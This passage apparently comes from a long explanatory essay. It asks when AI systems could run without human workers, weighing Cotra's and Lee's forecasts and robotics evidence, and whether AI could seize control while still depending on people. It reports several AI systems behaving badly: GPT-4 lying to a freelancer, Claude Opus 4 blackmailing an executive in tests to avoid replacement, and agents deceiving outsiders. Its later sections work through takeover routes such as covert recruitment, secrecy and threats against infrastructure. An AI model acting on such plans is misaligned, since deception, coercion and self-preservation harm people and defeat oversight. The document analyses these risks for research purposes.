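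Finally, restraint protects people only if every copy and every rival system capable of the attack holds back. If 1,000 such systems each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of attacking anyway, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. Copies of a single model are not independent, so they might all hold back or all make the same misjudgment. A system that expected another company's system to attack might also act first.

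No experiment has shown an AI holding back from an attack because it understood that it needed people. The agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 are weak evidence about whether such dependence would restrain an AI, because nothing they attacked was keeping them running.

### Attackers whom dependence doesn't deter

The argument assumes that the AI decides whether to attack infrastructure, but a person using AI could make that decision instead. An obedient model might follow instructions to carry out an attack that would eventually shut down its own data centre. Their own dependence on power and food would not deter some of these people either. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to bring about an apocalypse even though its members needed working infrastructure as much as their victims did.

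Accidents don't involve a decision to destroy anything, so an attacker's interest in survival can't prevent them. Examples include a worm that spreads further than its makers intended and an agent that damages equipment while trying to win a test.

The argument is therefore most reassuring about an intelligent AI that plans for the long term and is considering killing everyone soon. It applies much less to today's attackers, who are mainly criminals, governments, and AI agents that follow instructions in ways nobody wanted.

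### Could a small site outlast the collapse?

A commenter on an AI Impacts post objects that the post doesn't consider the problem from the AI's side. The commenter agrees that an AI would need people for at least some time, but says how long depends on how well it had prepared. For example, it might not need the whole grid if it had prepared one protected data centre beside a dam, with spare parts and a few people or robots to fit them.

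The chips would be relatively easy to keep running. One megawatt would power roughly 650 GPUs of the kind Meta used, including their cooling. At a loss of 9 percent a year, about 1,200 spares would keep all 650 going for 20 years, if the spares survived storage. Microsoft thought its sealed undersea data centres might work for as long as ten years with nobody on site. According to Microsoft's account of the test, its researchers suspected that the machines were so reliable partly because nobody was there to bump into them. But the test container drew its power from the shore, where people kept the supply running.

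Plans for data centres in space give a better idea of the maintenance needed, because sending a technician there would be so expensive. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) conservatively allows for 323 to 349 standard maintenance operations a year on a one-megawatt cluster, and about 3 to 4 tonnes of hardware. Robots would do the routine work, and people would handle rare failures that were harder to diagnose or repair. Engineers would still have to develop robots that could rescue other robots. A site on the ground would be simpler, without radiation or rocket launches, but its dam or solar farm would also need maintenance.

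A small site with a large stock of parts and a few dozen skilled people who had food could plausibly run for years after the grid failed. With only today's robots to maintain it, the site might last weeks or months before something broke that software couldn't work around. Cotra's figure of tens of millions of workers covers the people who support today's whole AI population and the industry that supplies it, so it is a poor guide to how many a single site would need.

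Such a site would be much weaker than the AI industry it came from. It could not make chips, so it would have to develop that ability before its spares ran out. If the collapse had left hundreds of millions of people alive, a few hundred GPUs and a small crew could do little to find them all. The survivors could switch the AI off by damaging a single dam.

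## When could AI systems do that work themselves?

Forecasts differ by decades. Ajeya Cotra thinks AI systems will probably be able to do without human labour within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of that happening within twenty years at under 10 percent. In 2026, humanoid robots got noticeably better at single factory tasks, and manufacturers shipped several times as many as the year before. But no one has shown them running a whole production line without people. To do without human labour, AI systems would also have to run mines, power stations and chip factories.

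### What counts as self-sufficient

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls a set of AI systems and its physical infrastructure self-sufficient if the AI systems "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after "every human being suddenly dropped dead". The infrastructure consists of the chips the systems run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. By "indefinitely" she means until the systems approach hard physical limits.

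AI systems surviving in an isolated data centre with stored spare parts would eventually need new chips to keep adding copies of themselves. They could at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by becoming more efficient, but those improvements would eventually run out.

Whether AI could do without people also depends on how widely it has been deployed. Suppose AI models could run every part of the industry, but people still built and maintained the power stations. If everyone died, the models might not be able to build robots fast enough to save the grid. Cotra wants her definition to reflect this. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to race to automate themselves as soon as AI can do the work, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years. A definition based only on ability would hide her important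 disagreement with people who think adoption would take decades.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds on the way to full automation. Each depends on what would happen to an industry's output if all the people in it stopped working. She gets six milestones by applying the thresholds to both AI research, which develops better models, and AI production, which covers chips, chip-making equipment, power stations and everything else needed to build and run AI.

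| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: machines produce something without people | AI agents make some progress with no human researchers | Machines make some chips and power with no human workers |
| Parity: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | Progress would slow more without AI than without human researchers | Output would fall more without AI than without human workers |
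| Supremacy: output would rise without people | Human researchers only slow the work down | Human workers only slow the work down |

A factory where people and AI together make 1,000 chips a day would have reached adequacy if it could make 10 a day without the people. It would have reached parity if it could make 600 without the people but only 400 without the AI, and supremacy if it could make 1,050 without the people.

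Machines can be extremely valuable without being adequate. Cotra points out that harvests would probably fall by well over 90 percent without modern farm machinery, but by 100 percent without people, because tractors can't run a farm by themselves. AI is past supremacy in chess, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong program.

An industry could be adequate in production without being self-sufficient. If an AI population ran on 100,000 chips and lost 9 percent of them a year, it would need 9,000 new chips a year to stay the same size. If the industry could make only 5,000 a year without people, it would be adequate, but the AI population would shrink.

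Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and may have reached it. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it. She expects parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI would learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Her forecast for factories and mines therefore depends heavily on her forecast for research.

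### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee thinks twenty years is the soonest it could plausibly happen. His median estimate is about fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

In his conversation with Cotra, Lee bases his forecast mostly on years of reporting about robots. Six years earlier, he had watched small robots deliver lunches across a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but they are still far from everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and thin profits are part of the reason. Waymo's self-driving taxis now work, but the company needs years to build up its fleet. He guesses that going from a prototype humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million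 or a billion cheap, durable machines would take 10 to 20 years.

He wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years. So the disagreement is mostly about physical work.

### Better minds or better bodies

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. If she is right, a better model could quickly improve robots that already exist. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are inadequate too.

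If a skilled operator can do a job by controlling a robot, the robot's hardware is good enough for that job and only its software is lacking. Binder (2026) argues along these lines in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that hardware is not the bottleneck. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines for underwater construction and surgery. Amputees farm and weld using split hooks with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, although users can feel some of the grip through the cable that works the hook.

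A test by Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, also supports Cotra. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56 percent of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, and 9 percent when trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so the improvement came from the data.

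More data may also bring benefits that don't appear in smaller tests. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that robots benefited from data on human behaviour only after their models had trained on enough varied robot data.

But Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The roboticist Benjie Holson has explained that towels suit current robots because folding them takes little force, a hand that just opens and closes, and precision of only one to three centimetres. A robot that folds towels well could still be unable to button a shirt.

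### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since the 1990s, quotes Holson's explanation to support a much more pessimistic view. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he wrote in September 2025 that it was "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to step into people's manual jobs within decades. He says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s, and many of the rest are suction cups.

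Brooks also thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. A video records where a hand moves but not how hard it presses or what it feels. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but anyone can check his point about the missing data.

Video of people is plentiful. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people upload 30 minutes of it to the company's app every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. At that rate, the video would reach 10 million hours in less than eight months. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that training a basic general-purpose robot model typically takes tens of millions of hours of data from real robots, and that only about 500,000 hours are available worldwide. Brooks and Figure disagree about whether video of people can substitute for a robot's own experience of touch and force.

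Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes robots with touch sensors and cameras in their hands that can pick out single pills, dispense exact volumes from a syringe and separate small objects from clutter. If these results hold up outside the company's demonstrations, they count against Brooks on sensing, but they don't show how long the fingers last.

Factories can also change the work to suit the robot. Binder suggests mounting tools on robot arms instead of having robots hold them, and Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. But under Cotra's definition, every plant the AI systems needed would have to complete these changes before people died.

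### Speed, errors and repairs

Factory trials in 2026 give mixed evidence on how fast robots work compared with people. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. City News Service reports that humanoids at a Chinese wheel-bearing maker took 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

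Error rates are falling quickly on individual tasks. Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto* reports that the success rate of Xiaomi's humanoid robots at fitting fasteners in its car factory rose from 90.2 percent in March to 98 percent in July. The robot had 76 seconds for each attempt, so at 98 percent it would still fail about once an hour. With a thousand such robots, somebody would have to deal with nearly a thousand failures an hour.

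Robots might correct some of the errors. In November, Xiaomi showed humanoids working an eight-hour shift on another task, and a wheeled robot stepped in when one dropped a part. But the company did not publish the number of errors or human interventions. Lee would also warn against extrapolating from 98 percent. He says Waymo's software could handle 99 percent of situations ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

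There is less evidence about wear on robots. Lee imagines a robot that must return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears down, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal many of its injuries. Salvador reports that a Figure robot at BMW's plant in South Carolina worked about 1,250 hours over ten months and moved more than 90,000 parts. A full-time employee would have worked more hours in that time, but the example shows that a humanoid can last much longer than a demonstration.

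It also did the same job the whole time. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that humanoids slow down or stop when a part changes or something unexpected happens. Repair work largely involves dealing with the unexpected, so robots will probably learn to load parts before they learn to repair other robots.

### Chip factories

In Lee's thought experiment, everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears before anyone can learn from them. AI systems would more likely spend years working beside the industry's experts first. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the experts' knowledge because the chips are so valuable. AI companies already want more advanced AI chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, can easily supply.

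Lee is less sure that automation would be worthwhile. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in a chip factory and that the remaining workers are there to fix things. If so, replacing them would save a company some salaries but might not speed up chip production much. Cotra replies that the benefit would come from building more factories in more places, since a shortage of trained workers limits expansion.

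TSMC's first factory in Arizona gives some evidence of how hard this unwritten knowledge is to move. In 2023 the company postponed production there, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan, but the factory was making chips in volume within four years of the start of construction. The lack of unwritten knowledge did delay the project, as Lee would expect, but by far less than the decades he imagines for an industry with no experts left. It is unknown whether AI systems could learn as much from the same technicians. One of the things Cotra would most like someone to measure is how many tasks in TSMC's factories still need a person, and there seems to be no good public account of that.

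### The last few percent

AI companies have strong reasons to automate chip factories, but weaker reasons to automate the thousands of suppliers that make minor chemicals, seals and spare parts. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem. Language models learned to write essays, program and answer history questions at around the same time from very broad training, so developers did not automate each task separately. She thinks robots may learn physical tasks in the same way.

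Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. A robot bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can carry boxes to it. Factories' purchases so far support his view. Salvador reports that five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year, while sales of humanoids for industrial and professional use came to about 7,000. The humanoids already working in factories have narrow jobs, and City News Service reports that they are not expected to take on wiring, welding or painting in car production for at least another eight years.

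A small gap in any one industry could stop everything. Binder uses US government data on 402 industries. Suppose AI systems needed all 402, and each had an independent 99 percent chance of being able to run without people. The chance that all 402 could run without people would be less than 2 percent. If each had a 99.9 percent chance, the combined chance would be 67 percent. But AI systems wouldn't need every industry, and they could find substitutes for some products. The chances also aren't independent if one kind of robot can do the missing work in every industry, which is essentially what Cotra expects.

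Binder has a different answer to people who doubt full automation. If people still had to do one task in every 20, he argues, workers could move from the other 19, and production could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers. That is a good reply to doubts about rapid growth. But even an economy that doubled every year would fail Cotra's test of self-sufficiency if it still needed people for that one task, because nobody would be left to do it if every human died.

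### Fourteen doublings

Estimates of how many humanoid robots exist differ. *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (The Straits Times) gives the International Federation of Robotics' first count. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports two Chinese industry figures. *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (An ninh Thủ đô) gives worldwide estimates from the research company Smart Analytics Global, and *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives another estimate.

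| Period | Humanoid robots | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use | The Straits Times |
| 2025 | About 14,400 shipped from China | Liao |
| First half of 2025 | 5,100 shipped | An ninh Thủ đô |
| First half of 2026 | 19,100 shipped | An ninh Thủ đô |
| First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 shipped | Yu |
| First half of 2026 | Over 40,000 shipped from China | Liao |

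Liao warns that the two Chinese figures are not comparable, because neither report gives its counting method. Shipments grew 3.7-fold according to Smart Analytics Global, whose figures are the only ones that compare the same half of each year.

Suppose production starts at a round 10,000 robots a year, which is roughly where it stood in 2025, and then doubles every year. After n years it would be

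10,000 × 2ⁿ

Production would reach 82 million a year after thirteen doublings and 164 million after fourteen, so it would pass 100 million in 2039. If it grew 3.7-fold every year instead, it would reach 100 million in about seven years. The forecasts in the two news reports are closer to yearly doubling. Bank of America expects shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, while Smart Analytics Global expects them to rise from 60,000 to 500,000.

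Cotra's ten-year forecast doesn't require manufacturers to make 100 million robots a year. If production doubled every year, they would have made about 20 million by the end of 2035, close to the tens of millions of people she guesses today's AI systems depend on. So if those robots could do what people do, there might be enough of them. She thinks such a trend is worth extrapolating once it is clear, as it has been for solar panels and batteries. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it starts, but does not accept that the robots will be good enough for it to start.

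Several things could break the trend, the simplest being a lack of buyers. According to The Straits Times, research institutions and companies collecting AI training data bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025, and carmakers were testing them in single or double digits. Research laboratories will not buy 100 million robots, so further growth depends on robots that pay for themselves. Centrum.cz reports that no one has yet publicly shown a humanoid doing so on a factory line. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced a worker who cost $30 an hour. Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing robots, estimates about 18 months at its current efficiency.

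The robot workforce would also grow more slowly if robots wore out quickly. To keep 100 million robots working, manufacturers would have to replace 100 million a year if each lasted one year, but only 10 million if each lasted ten.

Robot prices might also stop falling. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that engineers can't keep shrinking robots as they did computer chips, because robots have to lift loads. Brooks thinks robots might become four times cheaper at most. This may be too pessimistic, since batteries became about ten times cheaper without shrinking as chips did, but his argument is a good reason not to expect robot prices to fall like computing prices.

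Politics could also interfere. An ninh Thủ đô reports that in July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid robots and their parts. American companies develop many of the strongest AI models, but China makes most of the world's humanoids, so the ban separates some of the best models from most of the robots they could control.

The last doublings are also much harder than the first. In a single year, the fourteenth would add enough production capacity to make about 82 million more robots annually. The whole car industry, after more than a century, makes around 90 million vehicles a year.

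### If robots built the robots

That last obstacle might shrink if robots also built the factories. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to work out how quickly the economy could produce a copy of itself, including the robots and chips that replace its workers.

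He finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, partly because extra factories would have no workers. Robots would remove that limit. Even if people kept half the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

Binder expects growth to start more slowly. If AI that could do all human mental work appeared tomorrow, the economy's first doubling would take several years, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools to make more are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years.

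In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought discuss much faster growth, an "industrial explosion" in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines build copies of themselves, and finally factories assemble products with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill consider the case for doubling times as short as a week and how natural resources might limit growth.

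These calculations are about what happens after AI can do all the work, so we can't use them to predict when that will be. They matter for the disagreement because Lee allows 10 to 20 years between building a capable robot and having a very large number of them, and Binder's figures suggest this might take less time. If Binder is right about the delay, AI with human-level minds would have to arrive by the early 2030s for Cotra's ten-year date to hold.

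### Machines that grow

AI systems might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine very capable AI in a data centre directing people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She suggests AI might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She doesn't predict that this will happen first, but she finds it hard to give it a very low probability.

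The best argument for this route is that living things, such as plants, already grow without chip factories or supply chains. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* notes that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days. The reader speculates that AI could design large "biorobots" that grew as quickly and then built ordinary factories and mines. These machines would avoid the need for the long list of minor inputs because they would make most of their own parts.

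Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might need a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Cotra treats biology as evidence of what is possible, while Lee thinks it shows how much people still can't build. He compares the problem to flight, where aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building something that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

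Even if living machines reproduced quickly, they would not keep an AI running unless they could do its computing or make and power chips, and no known organism does either. Natural organisms also stop multiplying when they run out of food or something starts to eat them. And AI systems doing the research would still need to run experiments, some of which take as long as the organisms take to grow.

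How plausible this route seems depends mostly on how quickly an AI far more intelligent than any scientist could invent radically new technology. Cotra and Lee disagree about that too, and testing existing systems can't settle the question. It is reasonable to keep the possibility in mind, but not to forecast a date for it.

### What to watch until the end of 2029

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch: how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Neither has set numerical thresholds, but the following results would fit one forecast better than the other.

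| What to watch | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Production | About a million humanoids a year, mostly doing paid work | Far fewer, or most still in research and demonstrations |
| Hands | Robots connect cables and use tools in plants they have never seen | Robots still need weeks of training for each task |
| Repairs | Robots run for years, and other robots do most repairs | Human technicians handle most breakdowns |
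| Chip factories | Machines deal with unexpected faults while no one is there | Routine work becomes more automated, but the engineers stay |
| Minor suppliers | General-purpose robots take over odd jobs in mines and small plants | Automation reaches 95 to 99 percent, and people do the rest |

Some evidence will come sooner. Centrum.cz reports that Renault plans to have ten humanoid robots at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, and that Hyundai wants to start using them in 2028. If these companies keep to their plans and then order more, they have probably found the robots worth the money.

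Better measures than sales are also becoming available. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a measure from the Chinese company AGIBOT that multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and by their output relative to a task benchmark. Ten thousand robots each working autonomously for 1,000 hours a year at 40 percent of the benchmark would score 4 million hours. If the benchmark were a human worker's output, that would equal the work of roughly 2,000 full-time employees. For the research milestones, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* rates more than sixty research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates them, so repeating the ratings would show which tasks still need people.

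If specialised robots spread quickly but humanoids did not, Cotra would see AI taking over more of the industry that supports it, while Lee would see a sign that people remained essential for the last few tasks. They agree more about the significance of progress in general-purpose robots. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good, and Cotra says stagnation in general-purpose robotics would push back her dates for the robot route.

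## Could AI systems take control while they still need people?

AI systems could in principle take control while they still need people, because a system that depends on people's work doesn't necessarily depend on their consent. No existing system is known to be close to taking control. AI agents have hired a few people for ordinary jobs, and AI has changed people's minds in text conversations more than expert human persuaders could. But there is no documented case of an AI recruiting people to help it escape human control. Keeping control permanently would be harder than taking it, because as long as the AI systems needed workers, those workers could stop them.

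### Labour without consent

Whoever controls a power company benefits from the work of its engineers, who don't decide what the electricity is used for. An AI system that gained power over firms and governments would therefore not have to recruit tens of millions of workers one at a time. Their employees would already be at work, and many might not notice that anything had changed.

Rulers have often depended on people who never agreed to be ruled. Slaveholders in the American South relied on enslaved people to grow most of what they exported, yet slavery lasted there for more than two centuries. British India had around 300 million inhabitants and an elite civil service of only about a thousand, while Indians made up most of the soldiers, clerks and police. Being needed gave these people some power, but they still remained under that rule for generations. Unlike AI systems, though, the rulers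 in both cases had armed men there.

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world, in effect, and keep firm control of it while they still needed humans for key physical tasks. She concludes that people shouldn't wait until AI systems are obviously self-sufficient before putting safeguards in place.

An AI acting against its operators would still need some people's active help, especially early on. Someone might have to rent a building, or repair a machine when no company had asked them to. The AI could pay, deceive or threaten these people.

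### Hiring people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks, choose workers and pay them. More than 776,000 people had signed up by the time JURIST published *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), which points out that no legal system recognises an AI employer as a person. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* gives a later figure of over 800,000 profiles, but nobody outside the company knows how many of these people have earned anything. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes one real hire, in which an agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

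Most employers on the site still seem to be human. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 job listings and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so the 99 listings didn't necessarily come from AI agents. The site labelled 300 of the 303 listings as coming from humans, including all 99, so applicants had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI agent had posted a job.

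A later count by YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, was lower, with 72 of 779 listings naming an agent or bot as the employer. YeckehZaare warns that the public data can't confirm these labels. According to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*, the site's founder says people who use AI agents post most of the jobs. Four registered workers told the newspaper El País they had never received a job from an AI.

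Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings had drawn 50,953 applications, at a median payment of $25 per worker. Some people will also work without knowing why. iProfesional reports that someone in Porto accepted €9 to film themselves walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes, though the listing gave no reason.

The clearest cases of AI hiring come from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run real businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent hiring a barista for the company's café advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers without human help. Another agent hired two full-time workers for the company's shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that Claude had dismissed an employee while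 managing the staff of a San Francisco shop.

Workers at an AI-managed café in Stockholm corrected the AI's mistakes as well as following its orders. According to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the AI ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. An AI that ran a power station through people who only obeyed orders would not get such corrections.

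AI agents can hire people to do lawful work for a business that other people own and fund. To hire people against the owners' wishes, an agent would need money that nobody could freeze. According to Clubic, RentAHuman's terms make the person or company behind an agent responsible for what it does and for paying the workers, so the authorities have someone to question if they can identify that person or company.

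### Persuading and deceiving people

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

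The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for an average of eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching. They had been able to practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

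The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied the coached debaters. Claims persuaded people whether or not they were accurate, and people were hardly more likely to think they had been lied to when more of the claims were false.

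In a further experiment with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Getting someone to betray their employer would be much harder. The participants had volunteered for a survey, had no reason to resist, and gave up at most a pound. The AI's effect on their opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI that relied on persuasion would have to keep talking to its helpers, though it would usually do that anyway if it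 employed them.

There is less evidence about AI that deceives people to get their labour. In the best-known case, from 2023, testers examining GPT-4 before its release had it ask a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had given GPT-4 a good deal of help, so it did not recruit the worker on its own initiative, but the lie was its own. More capable models have since deceived outsiders without anyone asking them to, as AISI found in its July test runs.

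People can also contribute to a plan without being lied to, if each person sees only a small part of it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. They knew, however, that they were working for their own government in a war, which gave them a good reason not to ask questions.

### Threatening people

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices, where they could read and send a fictional company's email. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and had seen no sign of such behaviour in real use. The model was also trying to stop only one decision, which is much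 easier than forcing someone to keep working for years.

Criminals have used forced labour on a large scale. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that gangs might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia, and forcing them to run online scams. The gangs rely on guarded compounds. An AI could send threats to anyone who has a telephone, but it would need human or robotic guards to keep unwilling people working, and any human guards would have to be willing.

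### Control first, extinction later

RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that conquerors rarely try. They show enough force to make further resistance look pointless, and then rule the people who are left. Its example is Rotterdam, where German bombing in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered:

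1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

That is one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. At the same rate, an AI would have to kill about a million people to make the world's 8 billion surrender. A defender of the argument adds that once the AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, and could order some people to kill others.

The calculation leaves out the German army, which had invaded four days before the bombing and already held part of Rotterdam. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the fighting. Britain is a better test of bombing without an invasion. The Blitz killed about 43,000 civilians in a population of about 47 million, around seven times the Dutch share, but Britain kept fighting. Japan surrendered before anyone invaded its main islands, but only after losing several hundred thousand civilians and most of its navy.

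Deaths alone don't make people surrender either. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and there was nobody to surrender to. An AI would have to make clear who was attacking, what it wanted, and that the killing would stop if people obeyed. It would then need a way to enforce obedience in every town, as the Germans had.

The Dutch case is better evidence of what happens after a surrender. The Germans ran the country largely through its existing civil service and railways. In September 1944, about 30,000 railway workers went on strike. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed, and blocked food shipments to the west of the country for several weeks. Around 20,000 people died in that winter's famine, which also had other causes. The workers could refuse to cooperate, but the occupiers could replace the workers they needed and punish the rest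 of the population for the strike.

Allied armies ended the occupation in 1945. If AI systems controlled every country, there would be no outside army to remove them. The Observatory is therefore right that an AI could take control without meeting RAND's requirement that it survive without people, and that its control might lead to extinction much later. But Rotterdam is poor evidence that taking control would require few resources.

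### Thousands of helpers or tens of millions

In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss an economy in which AI directs people's physical work. Workers wear head cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them what to do. They need no training because the AI has the expertise. Cotra suggests that if millions of robots did most of the physical work, a few thousand people might be enough for the remaining odd jobs.

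Lee accepts that such an economy could in theory exist a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he disputes the number of people it would need, which he puts in the tens of millions because the odd jobs are so spread out. If a thousand human bodies were enough, he argues, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. So on his view, an AI population that needed only thousands of people would be close to needing none.

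The number of people an AI needs greatly affects how hard it would be to recruit them. If it needed 1,000 helpers, it would have to find one willing person in 8 million. Every large country has some people who would serve almost anyone for money or would be glad to see the present order fall. If it needed 10 million, it would have to find one willing person in 800, and the recruits would have to live in the right places.

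It also affects secrecy. If each of N people who know a secret has a chance p of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated in 2016, from three real conspiracies, that p might be as low as four in a million.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance of exposure in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4% |
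| 100,000 | 33% | 98% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Grimes's figure is very rough, because it comes from only three cases, all of which were exposed, and it assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk. An AI could also keep most of its helpers from knowing anything worth revealing. The Manhattan Project did this, but several people who worked on it still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Even so, the table suggests that an AI could stay hidden for long only if few people knowingly helped it. An AI with tens of millions of knowing helpers would have to rule openly or persuade people that it was still working for them.

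People's power to resist an AI that still needs them depends on their skills as well as their numbers. Ten thousand untrained people following its instructions through earpieces would have little bargaining power, because the AI could replace any of them with someone more desperate for work. The same number of engineers would have more, because each could halt a machine they understood. As AI systems learn the engineers' work, people could therefore lose much of their power to resist well before the last human job disappears.

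Hackenburg's results point to a small weakness in the earpiece arrangement. An AI held to a human pace was only as persuasive as a well-coached human, and a worker with an earpiece hears speech at an ordinary pace. That level of persuasiveness might be plenty for giving instructions, but it might not be enough to talk somebody out of a strike.

### Power and water as hostages

An AI that could cut off a city's electricity could threaten a blackout and demand cooperation, so it might not need anyone to like it or trust it. But people might not believe the threat, because the AI needs electricity too.

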